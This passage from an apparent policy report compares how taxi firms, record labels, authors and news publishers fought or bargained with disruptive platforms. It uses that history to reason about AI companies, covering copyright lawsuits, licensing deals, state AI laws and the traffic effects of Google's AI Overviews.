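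The German and Danish restrictions made Uber use licensed drivers but did not keep it out permanently. Uber left Denmark in 2017, when a new law required meters and other taxi equipment, but later returned through a local taxi company. In Germany, it expanded through licensed hire-car firms.

### Customers as political allies

Tzur (2017), in *Uber Über Regulation*, found that regulators in 77.5% of the 40 largest US cities approved ride-hailing, although organized taxi interests reduced acceptance somewhat. Collier, Dubal and Carter call the pattern "challenger capture". In Stigler's theory, the established industry obtains the rules it wants, but in this case the ride-hailing companies did, with the support of large numbers of customers and drivers.

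Collier, Dubal and Carter also doubt that customers had much power of their own. Customers and drivers are too scattered to organize, so they relied on "surrogate representation", in which a company organizes them and decides what they ask for. Drivers gained less from this than customers did, because the company's interests differed from theirs on pay and employment rights. Lawyers took up those issues in court but had not succeeded by 2018.

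In *Are We All Amazon Primed*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) develop this into a general theory of "platform power". They define a platform as a company, such as Uber, Amazon or Google, through which people get goods, services or information. If it is big enough, people come to rely on it daily, and politicians hesitate to interfere with it even before anyone lobbies them. Consumers both depend on and love the largest platforms, unlike U.S. Steel, which they only depended on, or Lego, which they only love.

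This power depends on customers being able to vote for the politicians concerned. Uber's passengers mostly live in the city where they ride, while Airbnb's guests live elsewhere, and Culpepper and Thelen use this difference to explain why many mayors have regulated Airbnb more strictly. The power is also weaker against courts and independent regulators. When Facebook urged Indians to support its free, restricted internet service, the telecoms regulator complained of an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the service in 2016.

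Customers may also start to think about an issue as citizens. Denmark's largest union made comic videos about a man named Poul Uberman, whose relatives and colleagues pointed out that untaxed rides were undermining the welfare state. The videos had 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

Mobilizing customers can have mixed results for the company as well. Uber's and Lyft's campaigns made US states more likely to legalize ride-hailing, but they also led to stricter rules to protect passengers. Columbia Business School's *When Customers Become Lobbyists* gives TikTok as a later example. TikTok asked its users to oppose a law that could ban it, but Congress passed the law in 2024.

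Austin, Texas, shows how much the level of government can matter. In 2016 its voters kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies left the city, then returned a year later when the Texas legislature overrode the rule. They needed this state preemption because their customers had not won the city vote for them.

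### What carries over to AI models

Chatbots resemble Uber more than Airbnb in this respect, because their users live and vote in every district. An AI company can also show those users a political message whenever it likes. A homework company that asked a legislature to ban chatbots from answering homework questions would be asking it to take away something many voters use.

Users are less useful to AI companies as allies against frontier safety rules. Culpepper and Thelen expect consumers to tolerate regulation that leaves a service as convenient as before, and a law requiring testing before release usually leaves it so. To win users' support against such a law, an AI company would have to persuade them that it threatened a product they could still use. So platform power probably helps AI companies more against incumbents seeking protection than against safety advocates.

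AI users also have more reasons to think as citizens. Few Uber passengers drove taxis for a living, but an office worker who uses a chatbot every day may also fear that it will replace her, or worry about what it tells her children. A campaign like the Danish one would have many such concerns to appeal to.

Thelen's account of Germany suggests that incumbents have to act before customers grow attached to a new service. Customers are already attached to general chatbots, but incumbents may still have time to act on AI for medicine or law, where existing licensing rules restrict what a company can sell.

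Compensation for taxi owners is the part of this history that applies least to AI. The state had created their permits, and in New York it had sold some of them at auction. A register showed who held each permit, and sale prices showed roughly what each holder had lost. A translation agency that loses its clients to AI has no permit that a government could buy back, and nobody can say exactly how much of its loss AI caused. A government could tax AI use as Quebec taxed rides, but it would struggle to decide who should get the money. Doctors and lawyers hold state licences, but they can't sell them, so there is no market price on which to base compensation. Copyright is closer to a taxi permit, since the law creates it and owners can sell it or borrow against it. But it only restricts copying and doesn't limit the number of competitors, as the permit system did.

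## Music, film and book rights holders, from file sharing to AI

Copyright gave record companies a legal claim against the people taking their business, which travel agents never had. Suing did not bring the customers back, but over about fifteen years the companies used copyright to close unlicensed music services and charge licensed ones. Since 2023, record companies, film studios, publishers and authors have tried to do the same with AI companies.

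### Recorded music after Napster

Napster, a free program for copying songs from other people's computers, appeared in June 1999. US recorded-music revenue peaked that year at $14.6 billion, according to the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade association. It fell by about 14% by 2002 and by more than half by 2014, to about $6.7 billion. The decline was too slow to count as a sudden collapse. After three years, the labels still had most of their income and could afford many lawyers.

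File sharing was one cause of falling album sales, and the sale of single songs was another. From 2003 Apple's iTunes store sold songs for 99 cents each, so people who wanted one song no longer had to buy the album. The economists Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf compared downloads with album sales over 17 weeks in late 2002 and found an effect on sales too small to distinguish from zero. Most other studies found that file sharing did reduce sales, though they disagree about how much.

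The labels sued Napster within six months of its launch. A federal appeals court largely sided with them in February 2001, and Napster closed that July. Its users moved to similar programs, and the labels sued the companies behind those too. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that a company is liable if it encourages its users to infringe copyright. From 2003 the RIAA also pursued about 35,000 individuals, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. It gave up in 2008, with sales still falling.

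The lawsuits established that nobody could build a large, lawful music service without the labels' permission. Spotify started in Sweden in 2008 but had to negotiate with the labels before it could open in the United States in 2011. The major labels obtained shares in the company as well as royalties. US recorded music revenue recovered to $17.7 billion in 2024, 84% of it from streaming. Adjusted for inflation, that was still more than a third below the 1999 peak.

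### The laws the labels wanted

The laws that helped the labels most passed before Napster launched. A 1995 law gave owners of recordings a right to payment for some digital transmissions. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned tools for breaking copy protection and gave websites a strong reason to remove infringing copies when the owner complained.

Attempts to restrain the technology itself mostly failed. A 2002 Senate bill would have required copy protection in computers and other digital devices, but computer makers opposed it and it never reached a vote. Ten years later, the music and film industries backed two bills to cut off foreign pirate sites from search engines and payment companies. Wikipedia closed its English site for a day in protest, Google asked its visitors to sign a petition, and Congress shelved both bills within days. Three years later, Uber also rallied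 its users in a political fight in New York.

Congress was more willing to set up systems for paying rights holders. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created a body to collect streaming royalties for songwriters, and the House passed its version by 415 votes to none. The streaming companies supported it because the act also protected them from lawsuits over songs whose owners they couldn't find.

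### Tower Records

Record shops lost the same customers as the labels but got nothing from the recovery. The Tower Records chain had sales of about $1 billion in 1999. It filed for bankruptcy in 2004 and again in 2006, and closed its US shops at the end of that year. Besides downloads, Tower was hurt by its heavy borrowing to expand and by discount stores such as Best Buy, which sold CDs very cheaply to attract shoppers.

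Tower owned the discs on its shelves but not the rights to the music on them, so it could not sue anyone for copying a song, and Spotify did not need its permission. The record shops' trade association did sue Sony in 2000 over CDs that directed buyers to Sony's own online shop, a complaint much like the one travel agents made about airline websites.

Tower's former Japanese business still has shops. Japanese law lets record companies fix the retail price of CDs, so discount stores can't undercut specialist ones. That probably helped the shops survive, although Japanese customers also kept buying CDs for longer than Americans did.

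### Inputs with no clear owner

Unlike Napster, AI companies copy music, films and books to train models, which then produce new material. In *Growth at the Resource Frontier*, Beraja and Yuchtman (2026) develop their idea of contestable inputs into a theory of how economies grow.

In their account, an innovator finds a use for something that had seemed worthless or out of reach, so the law doesn't say clearly who owns it. The innovator takes it without asking because the expected profits are very large. Other people then claim it, and courts or legislators decide who owns it. In Pennsylvania, early oil prospectors drained fields that ran under their neighbours' land, and the state's supreme court ruled in 1889 that oil and gas belonged to whoever brought them up. The taker can also lose, as electric companies did in 1889 when New York City cut down thousands of feet of the wires they had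 strung over its streets that decade.

An innovator will usually pay if somebody else's ownership is clear from the start. DuPont needed the by-products of oil refining to make plastics. Oil companies plainly owned these by-products, so DuPont bought them, and in 1981 it bought the oil company Conoco. The legal position of online text was less clear, because copyright covered the text but nobody knew whether training a model on it was lawful. Beraja and Yuchtman describe the AI companies' decision to use it anyway as a calculated gamble.

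A free input can account for most of a company's profit. Beraja and Yuchtman estimate this for online advertising, which relies on data that users never sold. Targeted advertisements cost about 50% more than untargeted ones and make up 74% of all advertisements. If an untargeted advertisement costs $1, 100 advertisements bring in $137, and $37 of that, or 27%, comes from the users' data. Google and Meta keep 30 to 40% of their revenue as operating profit, so the data accounts for more than two-thirds of that profit.

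They offer no such estimate for AI training. Although all the books in the world may be worth a great deal to an AI company, any single book adds almost nothing to a model, so an author negotiating alone has very little bargaining power. A label with hundreds of thousands of recordings has much more.

### Why they sue over training

The output of AI models is the greatest commercial threat to musicians and novelists because it competes with their work. But copyright protects particular works, not styles or genres. A new AI-generated country ballad that doesn't closely resemble any existing song probably doesn't infringe copyright, even if it takes many listeners from human singers.

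Training is easier to challenge in court because it involves making copies, and the owner can list the works copied. US law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that someone wilfully infringes, without proof of loss. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that Universal Music and Sony Music sued Suno, a company whose models generate songs, in September 2026 over 60,202 recordings. At those rates, the damages could range from about $45 million to $9 billion. Complete Music Update's *Universal has settled its lawsuit with Udio* gives the risk of such awards as a reason for Suno and its rival Udio to settle.

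The output can still matter in court, because fair use depends partly on what the copying does to the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about whether competition from AI-written books counts as harm to that market. William Alsup, in the authors' case against Anthropic, compared this objection to complaining that schools teach children to write. Vince Chhabria, in a similar case against Meta, thought that a flood of AI-written books could make training unlawful in many cases. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had produced no real evidence of such harm.

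A rights holder can win a case over AI training and still face competition from the AI company. Suno released new models, v6, in September 2026 and said it had trained them without any data from Universal or Sony. If that is true, neither label has a claim over v6's training, but v6 can still compete with their artists.

### What AI has cost them so far

The labels' losses after 1999 show up in their accounts, but so far their losses to AI mostly don't. *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, roughly half of all new uploads. But uploading a song costs almost nothing, and an uploaded song may never be played. In late 2025 Deezer put such tracks at about 0.5% of streams, and thought most of those streams came from fraudsters using bots. The share may well have risen since. Global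 recorded-music revenue grew by 4.8% in 2024, its tenth year of growth in a row.

Campaigners tend to quote forecasts. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, cites a study's estimate that AI could cut artists' incomes by a quarter within four years (Blackburn, in *AI could endanger the music industry*). This looks like a 2024 forecast commissioned by CISAC, a federation of the societies that collect royalties for creators. These societies have an obvious interest in the result. Blackburn's other example is an actual loss. A man in North Carolina took $10 million in royalties between 2017 and 2024 using AI-generated songs. This was fraud, which streaming services can fight without any new AI law.

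Industry totals can hide individual losses. A composer of background music for advertisements may already have lost most of her clients, but her income would hardly affect the totals. Large rights holders, though, still have the income to pay for lawsuits and lobbying.

### Anthropic's settlement with authors

The largest payment so far went to authors and publishers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval in July 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the usual minimum of $750. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works.

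The settlement compensated rights holders for piracy. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that Alsup had already ruled that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally. At an assumed price of $30 each, one copy of every book on the list would have cost about $14.5 million, or 1% of the settlement. An AI company that follows Alsup's ruling can therefore train on books cheaply, and authors can expect no regular income from that training.

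The settlement also left a lot unresolved. Authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying but kept any claims over what its models produce and over anything it did from August 25, 2025 onwards. The settlement set no precedent for other companies, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, and about 100 of the authors and publishers who opted out filed their own lawsuits.

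Many authors were angry about who got the money. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that publishers take half of each payment if they still hold the rights, so Bloomsbury expected about $21 million for its 14,087 titles. Books qualified only if someone had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. One author complained that her publisher had failed to register three of her books but would collect half the money for the two it did register. Three law firms and one class member filed appeals in August, which could delay the payments.

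### The labels' deals with AI music companies

The three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. They did not stay together for long.

| Rights holder | AI company | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Music | Udio | Settled in October 2025 and granted a licence |
| Warner Music | Udio and Suno | Settled with both in November 2025 and granted licences |
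| BMG and Believe | Suno | Signed licensing deals in 2026 |
| Universal Music and Sony Music | Suno | Still suing, with a second case since September 2026 |
| GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters | Suno | Won in a Munich court in July 2026 |

The deals changed what Suno sells. It retired its old models when it released v6 and now limits how many songs a subscriber can download each month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). The limits matter to labels because they make it harder to fill Spotify with AI-generated songs. Universal's deal with Udio included a payment for past use as well as licences for recordings and songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*.

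Universal and Sony continued their case against Suno, and in September 2026 Suno admitted that it had taken audio from YouTube to train its earlier models. It also accused the labels of extending an unlawful monopoly over music. The labels now argue that Suno trained v6 indirectly on unlicensed music too (Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). On October 30 Suno asked the court to pause the labels' second suit until a judge rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A fair use ruling for Suno would presumably make future licences much cheaper.

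Film studios have also sued AI companies and made deals with them. Disney and NBCUniversal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. That December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The plan fell through in March 2026 when OpenAI shut Sora down. A licensing deal with an AI company is risky to rely on if the company can drop the product at any time.

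### Whether payment ended the opposition

Payment did end some lawsuits. Warner was suing Suno until November 2025, and ten months later Suno named Warner as a partner in the launch of v6. Warner now earns money when Suno does well, so it has much less reason to want rules that would slow Suno down. It may still want strict enforcement against AI companies that don't pay, which would benefit Suno too. Truckers with permits had a similar interest in keeping out truckers without them.

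But each deal covers only the people who signed it. The publisher Round Hill Music sued Suno in August 2026 for damages it thinks could exceed $1 billion, and has said it doesn't intend to settle. The Canadian and Danish royalty societies have also sued, as have the singer Jason Isbell and three other artists, who object to Suno's use of their names and likenesses.

The deals also led to new disputes over money. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the musicians (Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians' union sues UMG and Warner Music*). The union relies on a contract clause on new uses of recordings, so session musicians without such a contract would have a harder time making this claim. Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*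 (2026) reports that Universal lets its artists choose whether AI companies may train on their work, which may prevent some of these disputes.

Licensing deals seem to draw the richest members out of the opposition first. The musicians and authors who remain have more compelling stories but less money for lawyers and lobbyists.

### The British data bill

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. Creators wanted companies to have to ask first. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest in February 2025, and over 400 artists and executives, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, later signed an open letter to the prime minister.

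British rights holders had no copyright bill to amend, so their allies used a data bill already before Parliament. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed that AI companies should have to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. This would have made lawsuits much easier, because owners can't sue over copying they don't know about. The Lords voted for versions of the proposal several times, but the House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed it every time.

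The bill became law in June 2025 without Kidron's proposal. The government promised reports on copyright and AI instead, and later stopped treating the opt-out as its preferred policy. The campaign prevented a loss but did not get the disclosure rule it wanted.

Even a victory might have had limited effect, since a company can train its models in another country. In 2025, Getty dropped its main claim over training from its British case against Stability AI because it could not show that any of the training took place in Britain.

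### Hollywood and SB 1047

In September 2024 more than 125 actors, directors, writers and musicians, including J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes and Jane Fonda, urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also supported it. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and guard against disasters such as attacks on power grids. It would not have addressed copyright or copies of actors' faces.

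Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Less than two weeks earlier, he had signed two bills SAG-AFTRA wanted that restrict the use of digital replicas of living and dead performers. The union had struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI, so it was well organized and knew what to ask for. The narrow rules for its own trade passed easily, roughly as Grossman and Helpman's model would predict, because they cost AI companies very little.

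Most of the signatories were individuals, and the big studios did not campaign for the bill. A studio has little to gain from a law against catastrophic risks. It owns copyrights it can license, and it may hope to make films more cheaply with AI. An actor can worry as much as anyone else about an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, and newspapers will report her concerns.

### Tennessee and the moratorium on state laws

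In March 2024, Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which PYMNTS describes as the first state law to protect performers against AI impersonation. Tennessee law already barred businesses from using a person's name or image without permission, and the Act extended that protection to voices. It also covers software whose main purpose is to make unauthorized copies of someone's voice or likeness, and lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. Both houses passed it unanimously. Nashville's music business is a large local employer, and the state has no big AI companies to oppose the Act.

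In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate version tied the ban to federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Blackburn worried that it would block the ELVIS Act. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican promoting the moratorium, insisted that it wouldn't, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025).

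Blackburn was willing to accept a moratorium that spared her state's musicians. She privately proposed a two-year pause that exempted existing state laws, according to Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered-down state AI pause* (2025). At the end of June she and Cruz announced a five-year version, with exemptions for laws protecting children and artists' voices. But these applied only to laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which might have made the exemptions worthless, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025). Songwriters of North America rejected the compromise as "far too tech industry-friendly" in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

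Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1. That margin overstates the opposition to the provision, because the compromise had looked likely to pass only hours before, and even Cruz voted for deletion once he had lost (Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

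The music industry can claim some credit for the removal of the AI regulation moratorium. It gave a loyal Republican senator from Tennessee, whose vote was crucial in a closely divided Senate, more reason to object initially. But according to TIME (2025), she abandoned the compromise mainly because child-safety campaigners criticized it. AI safety advocates, most Republican governors, and parents who blamed technology companies for their children's deaths had also opposed the moratorium. Complete Music Update's *Music industry welcomes removal of AI regulation moratorium* (2025) quotes the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' groups, calling the moratorium "dangerous and unwise".

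Most of the musicians were defending their own law, the ELVIS Act, but the vote also helped safety advocates a great deal because the moratorium would have blocked state frontier safety rules too.

### Preemption proposals since the vote

Later proposals could separate the two groups. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws and asking for a draft federal law to override them. The order said the draft should spare state laws on child safety but did not mention artists. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)).

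The ELVIS Act mostly covers how people use AI, so a ban limited to state laws on AI development might leave most of it in force. Musicians therefore have less reason to fight this draft than they had to fight the moratorium. State frontier safety rules apply to developers and would be much more exposed to the ban. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group objected that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

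A national law on voices would further weaken rights holders' interest in state laws. The NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn sponsors with members of both parties, would protect everyone's voice and likeness from unauthorized AI copies. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on June 18, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). The major labels, YouTube and OpenAI support the idea, and the backing of the latter two suggests that it would not burden AI companies much. On September 30 Cruz blocked Blackburn's attempt to pass a deepfake bill in the full Senate (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)).

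Some artists have kept supporting safety campaigns since the SB 1047 letter. In October 2025 the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. But copyright draws more signatures. In March 2025 more than 400 people from film and music wrote to the White House to oppose letting AI companies train on their work freely, about three times as many as had signed for SB 1047. Safety advocates can probably count on individual artists and sometimes on their unions, but they can expect help from labels and studios only when the same bill threatens both.

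## News publishers, from search links to AI answers

News publishers lost much of their advertising to the internet long before AI began to take their readers. American newspapers sold $19.6 billion of classified advertisements in 2000 and about $4.6 billion in 2012, as people moved to websites such as Craigslist, where most advertisements were free. Display advertising, which runs beside articles, went largely to Google and Facebook. Newspapers' total advertising revenue fell from $49.4 billion in 2005 to $27.6 billion in 2009, partly because of the recession, and to about $10 billion by 2022.

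A fall of 44% in four years is slightly too slow to count as a sudden collapse, and it gave publishers time to campaign. They mostly asked governments to make Google and Facebook pay for showing headlines and extracts, rather than to restrict online advertising. The platforms replied that their links already sent publishers visitors for free.

### The European publishers' right

Germany passed a law in 2013 that let publishers charge for extracts, and Google stopped showing extracts from publishers that would not waive payment. Axel Springer, which publishes the newspaper *Bild*, held out for two weeks in 2014, but waived payment after visits from Google's search results fell by almost 40%. Spain's 2014 law did not let publishers waive payment, so Google closed Google News there until 2022. Traffic to Spanish publishers fell, according to research cited in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on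 Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026).

In 2019 the European Union gave press publishers a right over the online use of their articles for two years after publication. The right does not cover links or "very short extracts". France was the first country to apply it, and Google again stopped showing extracts unless publishers let it use them for free. Most French publishers agreed.

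The French competition authority then ordered Google to negotiate in good faith. In early 2021 Google agreed to pay about $76 million over three years to a group of 121 publications. Reuters reported that *Le Monde* would get $1.3 million a year and a local paper in the Haute-Marne $13,741. The authority fined Google €500 million that year over how it had negotiated, and another €250 million in 2024, partly because Google had used publishers' articles for its chatbot without telling them. Together the fines were more than ten times the three-year payment, but the money went to the French state. The right was worth little to publishers until a regulator forced Google to bargain.

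### Australia's bargaining code

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 relied on competition policy instead of copyright. Any platform the treasurer designated had to bargain with news businesses. If they could not agree on a price, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer. This discourages extreme offers because they would probably lose.

Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. Facebook removed news for about a week and also took down the pages of some health departments and emergency services. It restored news after the government agreed to amend the code so that the treasurer would consider a platform's existing deals before designating it.

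Both companies then signed deals with large publishers such as News Corp and Nine. The amounts were confidential, but Rod Sims, who then chaired the competition regulator, put the total at more than A$200 million a year. Facebook refused deals with The Conversation, a site for academics' articles, and with the public broadcaster SBS.

The treasurer never designated any company under the code, so the threat of the code alone produced the money. In March 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals. The government responded that December with a plan to charge large platforms a fee, which they could reduce by paying publishers.

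### Canada's Online News Act

Canada's 2023 law applied to large platforms without a minister's decision. Parliament's budget office had estimated that it would bring publishers C$329 million a year. Meta avoided the law by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory estimated that Canadian news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on the two platforms.

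Google also threatened to remove news, but then agreed to pay C$100 million a year, about 30% of the budget office's estimate. Private broadcasters can receive at most 30% of this money, and the public broadcaster at most 7%. The rest goes to newspapers and online publishers, including small ones.

Meta could drop news because, by its own count, news made up less than 3% of what its users saw. A search engine that could not find news would be noticeably worse. Publishers therefore have more bargaining power over Google, and over AI companies whose users ask about current events, than they had over Facebook.

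### The American bill

The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let US publishers bargain jointly with platforms without breaking antitrust law. Its sponsors excluded newspapers with more than 1,500 full-time employees to answer the complaint that it would mostly help big companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 15 to 7 in September 2022. Its supporters tried to attach it to a defence bill that December, but congressional leaders left it out after Meta threatened to remove news from its platform in the United States. The committee approved it again in 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it.

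American publishers got nothing from Congress. Some Republicans disliked helping newspapers they considered hostile, and several civil-liberties groups opposed charging for links. In California, legislators dropped a bill to charge for links in August 2024 in return for a fund that Google and the state would pay into.

### How AI answers replace a visit

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI answers at the top of search results, to everyone in the United States. Google's software predicts whether an overview would help with a question. If so, it finds relevant pages, and a model writes a summary based on them, with links to some of the sources. Basing the summary on these pages is called grounding. A reader who is satisfied with the summary doesn't need to open the article, so the publisher gets no advertising income and no chance to sell a subscription.

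Grounding, unlike the training at issue in most copyright disputes over AI, requires a continuing supply of new articles. A model trained last year has no information about yesterday's election, so an AI company needs recent articles to answer questions about it.

Publishers can block most AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) without disappearing from Google. But Google used its search crawler for AI Overviews too. A publisher that wanted to stay out of the overviews had to limit how much of its articles Google could show in ordinary results, or leave the search engine.

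### How much traffic publishers have lost

The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The 1,065 participants, all Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer, installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 randomly chosen participants, the extension also removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in this group and the control group noticed no change or were unsure.

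Overviews were due to appear in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw them clicked on 0.38 ordinary links on average, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid them. So the overviews reduced clicks by 38%, or 39.8% in a later version that the researchers describe in ProMarket. The two groups clicked about equally often when no overview was due, which suggests they were otherwise alike. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page.

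These figures imply that overviews cut visits to outside websites by roughly 16% across all searches. The experiment covered every type of website, so the effect on news sites may be larger or smaller.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, analysed 68,879 different searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. The difference remained after allowing for the type of question and people's habits, but this was not an experiment. The researchers identified which searches produced overviews by rerunning them in April, so they probably misclassified some pages.

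Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly did not yet have AI Overviews. Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others between May and December 2024. Around 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect came from American readers, they made 12 to 14% fewer visits.

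News sites' own figures show much larger losses. Google sent 33% less search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to the web traffic measurement company Chartbeat (University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a smaller median fall of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, from a survey of premium publishers.

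AI Overviews probably caused only part of the 33% fall. They appeared in 18% of searches in Pew's sample from March 2025 and 42% in the experiment ten months later. If those figures fairly measure their spread, the experiment's results imply that clicks fell by about 10% over those months. The 33% is also measured from November 2024, when traffic was unusually high. beSpacific's *Global publisher* gives the total fall since May 2023 as only 21%, so traffic must have been about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. The US presidential election may explain some of that increase.

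But the fall has continued. Google search traffic to publishers dropped 34% in the year to July 2026, according to Chartbeat data in Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026). The election can't explain that drop. Some readers may have moved to chatbots, to video, or to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like version of search.

Small publishers seem to have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, it fell by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47% at medium-sized sites and 22% at large ones (Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026)). If Chartbeat grouped the sites by their latest size, these figures would exaggerate the difference, because sites that lost most of their readers would have moved into the small group.

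### Google's reply

Google disputes that overviews take visits from websites. It said Pew used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches. It argues that overviews lead people to search more and that the remaining clicks are more valuable. In August 2025 it said that the total number of clicks it sends to websites had been roughly stable over the year.

The experiment contradicts parts of this. Hiding the overviews did not change how often people searched. People who saw overviews also spent no longer on the sites they visited, and were no less likely to leave immediately. But the experiment lasted only two weeks, which may be too short to show whether better answers gradually lead people to use Google more.

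Google's claim about total clicks could be true even if publishers are right about their own losses, because the clicks may have gone to other sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found that Reddit communities received more comments after exposure to AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit.

People in the experiment were just as satisfied with search when the overviews were missing. This finding could help publishers politically, since the US commission on travel agents refused to help them mainly because consumers had gained from online booking. But satisfaction is a weak measure of benefit, because someone might save several minutes a day without mentioning it in a survey.

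### Did AI answers close any news sites?

Google also changed how it ranks websites in September 2023 and March 2024, and some independent sites almost vanished from its results. AI Overviews launched in May 2024, so they can't have caused any earlier loss of traffic.

| Site | What happened | Likely role of AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| HouseFresh, which reviews air purifiers | Laid off most of its staff in spring 2024 | Little or none, since its traffic collapsed before May 2024 |
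| Giant Freakin Robot, entertainment news | Announced its closure in late 2024 | Small, since its decline followed the ranking changes |
| The Planet D, a travel blog | Closed after losing about 90% of its traffic | Possibly large, and its owners blamed AI Overviews, but ranking changes also hurt many travel blogs |
| Business Insider | Cut 21% of its staff in May 2025 | Partial, since search traffic fell 55% in three years and AI Overviews existed only for the last of them |
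| The Washington Post | Cut about a third of its staff in February 2026 | Partial, since search traffic fell by nearly half in three years, but it also lost over 250,000 subscribers after its owner blocked an endorsement in 2024 |

None of these is a clear case of AI answers destroying a news publisher. The losses at small sites are large enough that such cases could exist, but a site with three employees can close without anyone investigating why.

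### The American lawsuits

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued Google in September 2025, some months after the homework company Chegg brought a similar case. Penske argued that websites had always let Google copy their pages in return for visitors, and that Google was now using its search monopoly to demand the same pages for AI answers that kept visitors away. Penske called this coercive reciprocal dealing, which means forcing a trading partner to supply one thing in order to get another.

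Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both cases on September 30, 2026. Penske had only expected to receive traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement", according to Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. Penske also alleged tying, which means selling one product only to customers who take another, but the plaintiffs failed to show that search and AI Overviews were separate products, according to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*. Their definition of the market that Google was supposedly trying to monopolize was also too vague.

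Penske had no contract for its search traffic, unlike travel agents, who had contracts with the airlines. Judge Mehta acknowledged publishers' financial trouble but said antitrust law was no substitute for legislation, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026).

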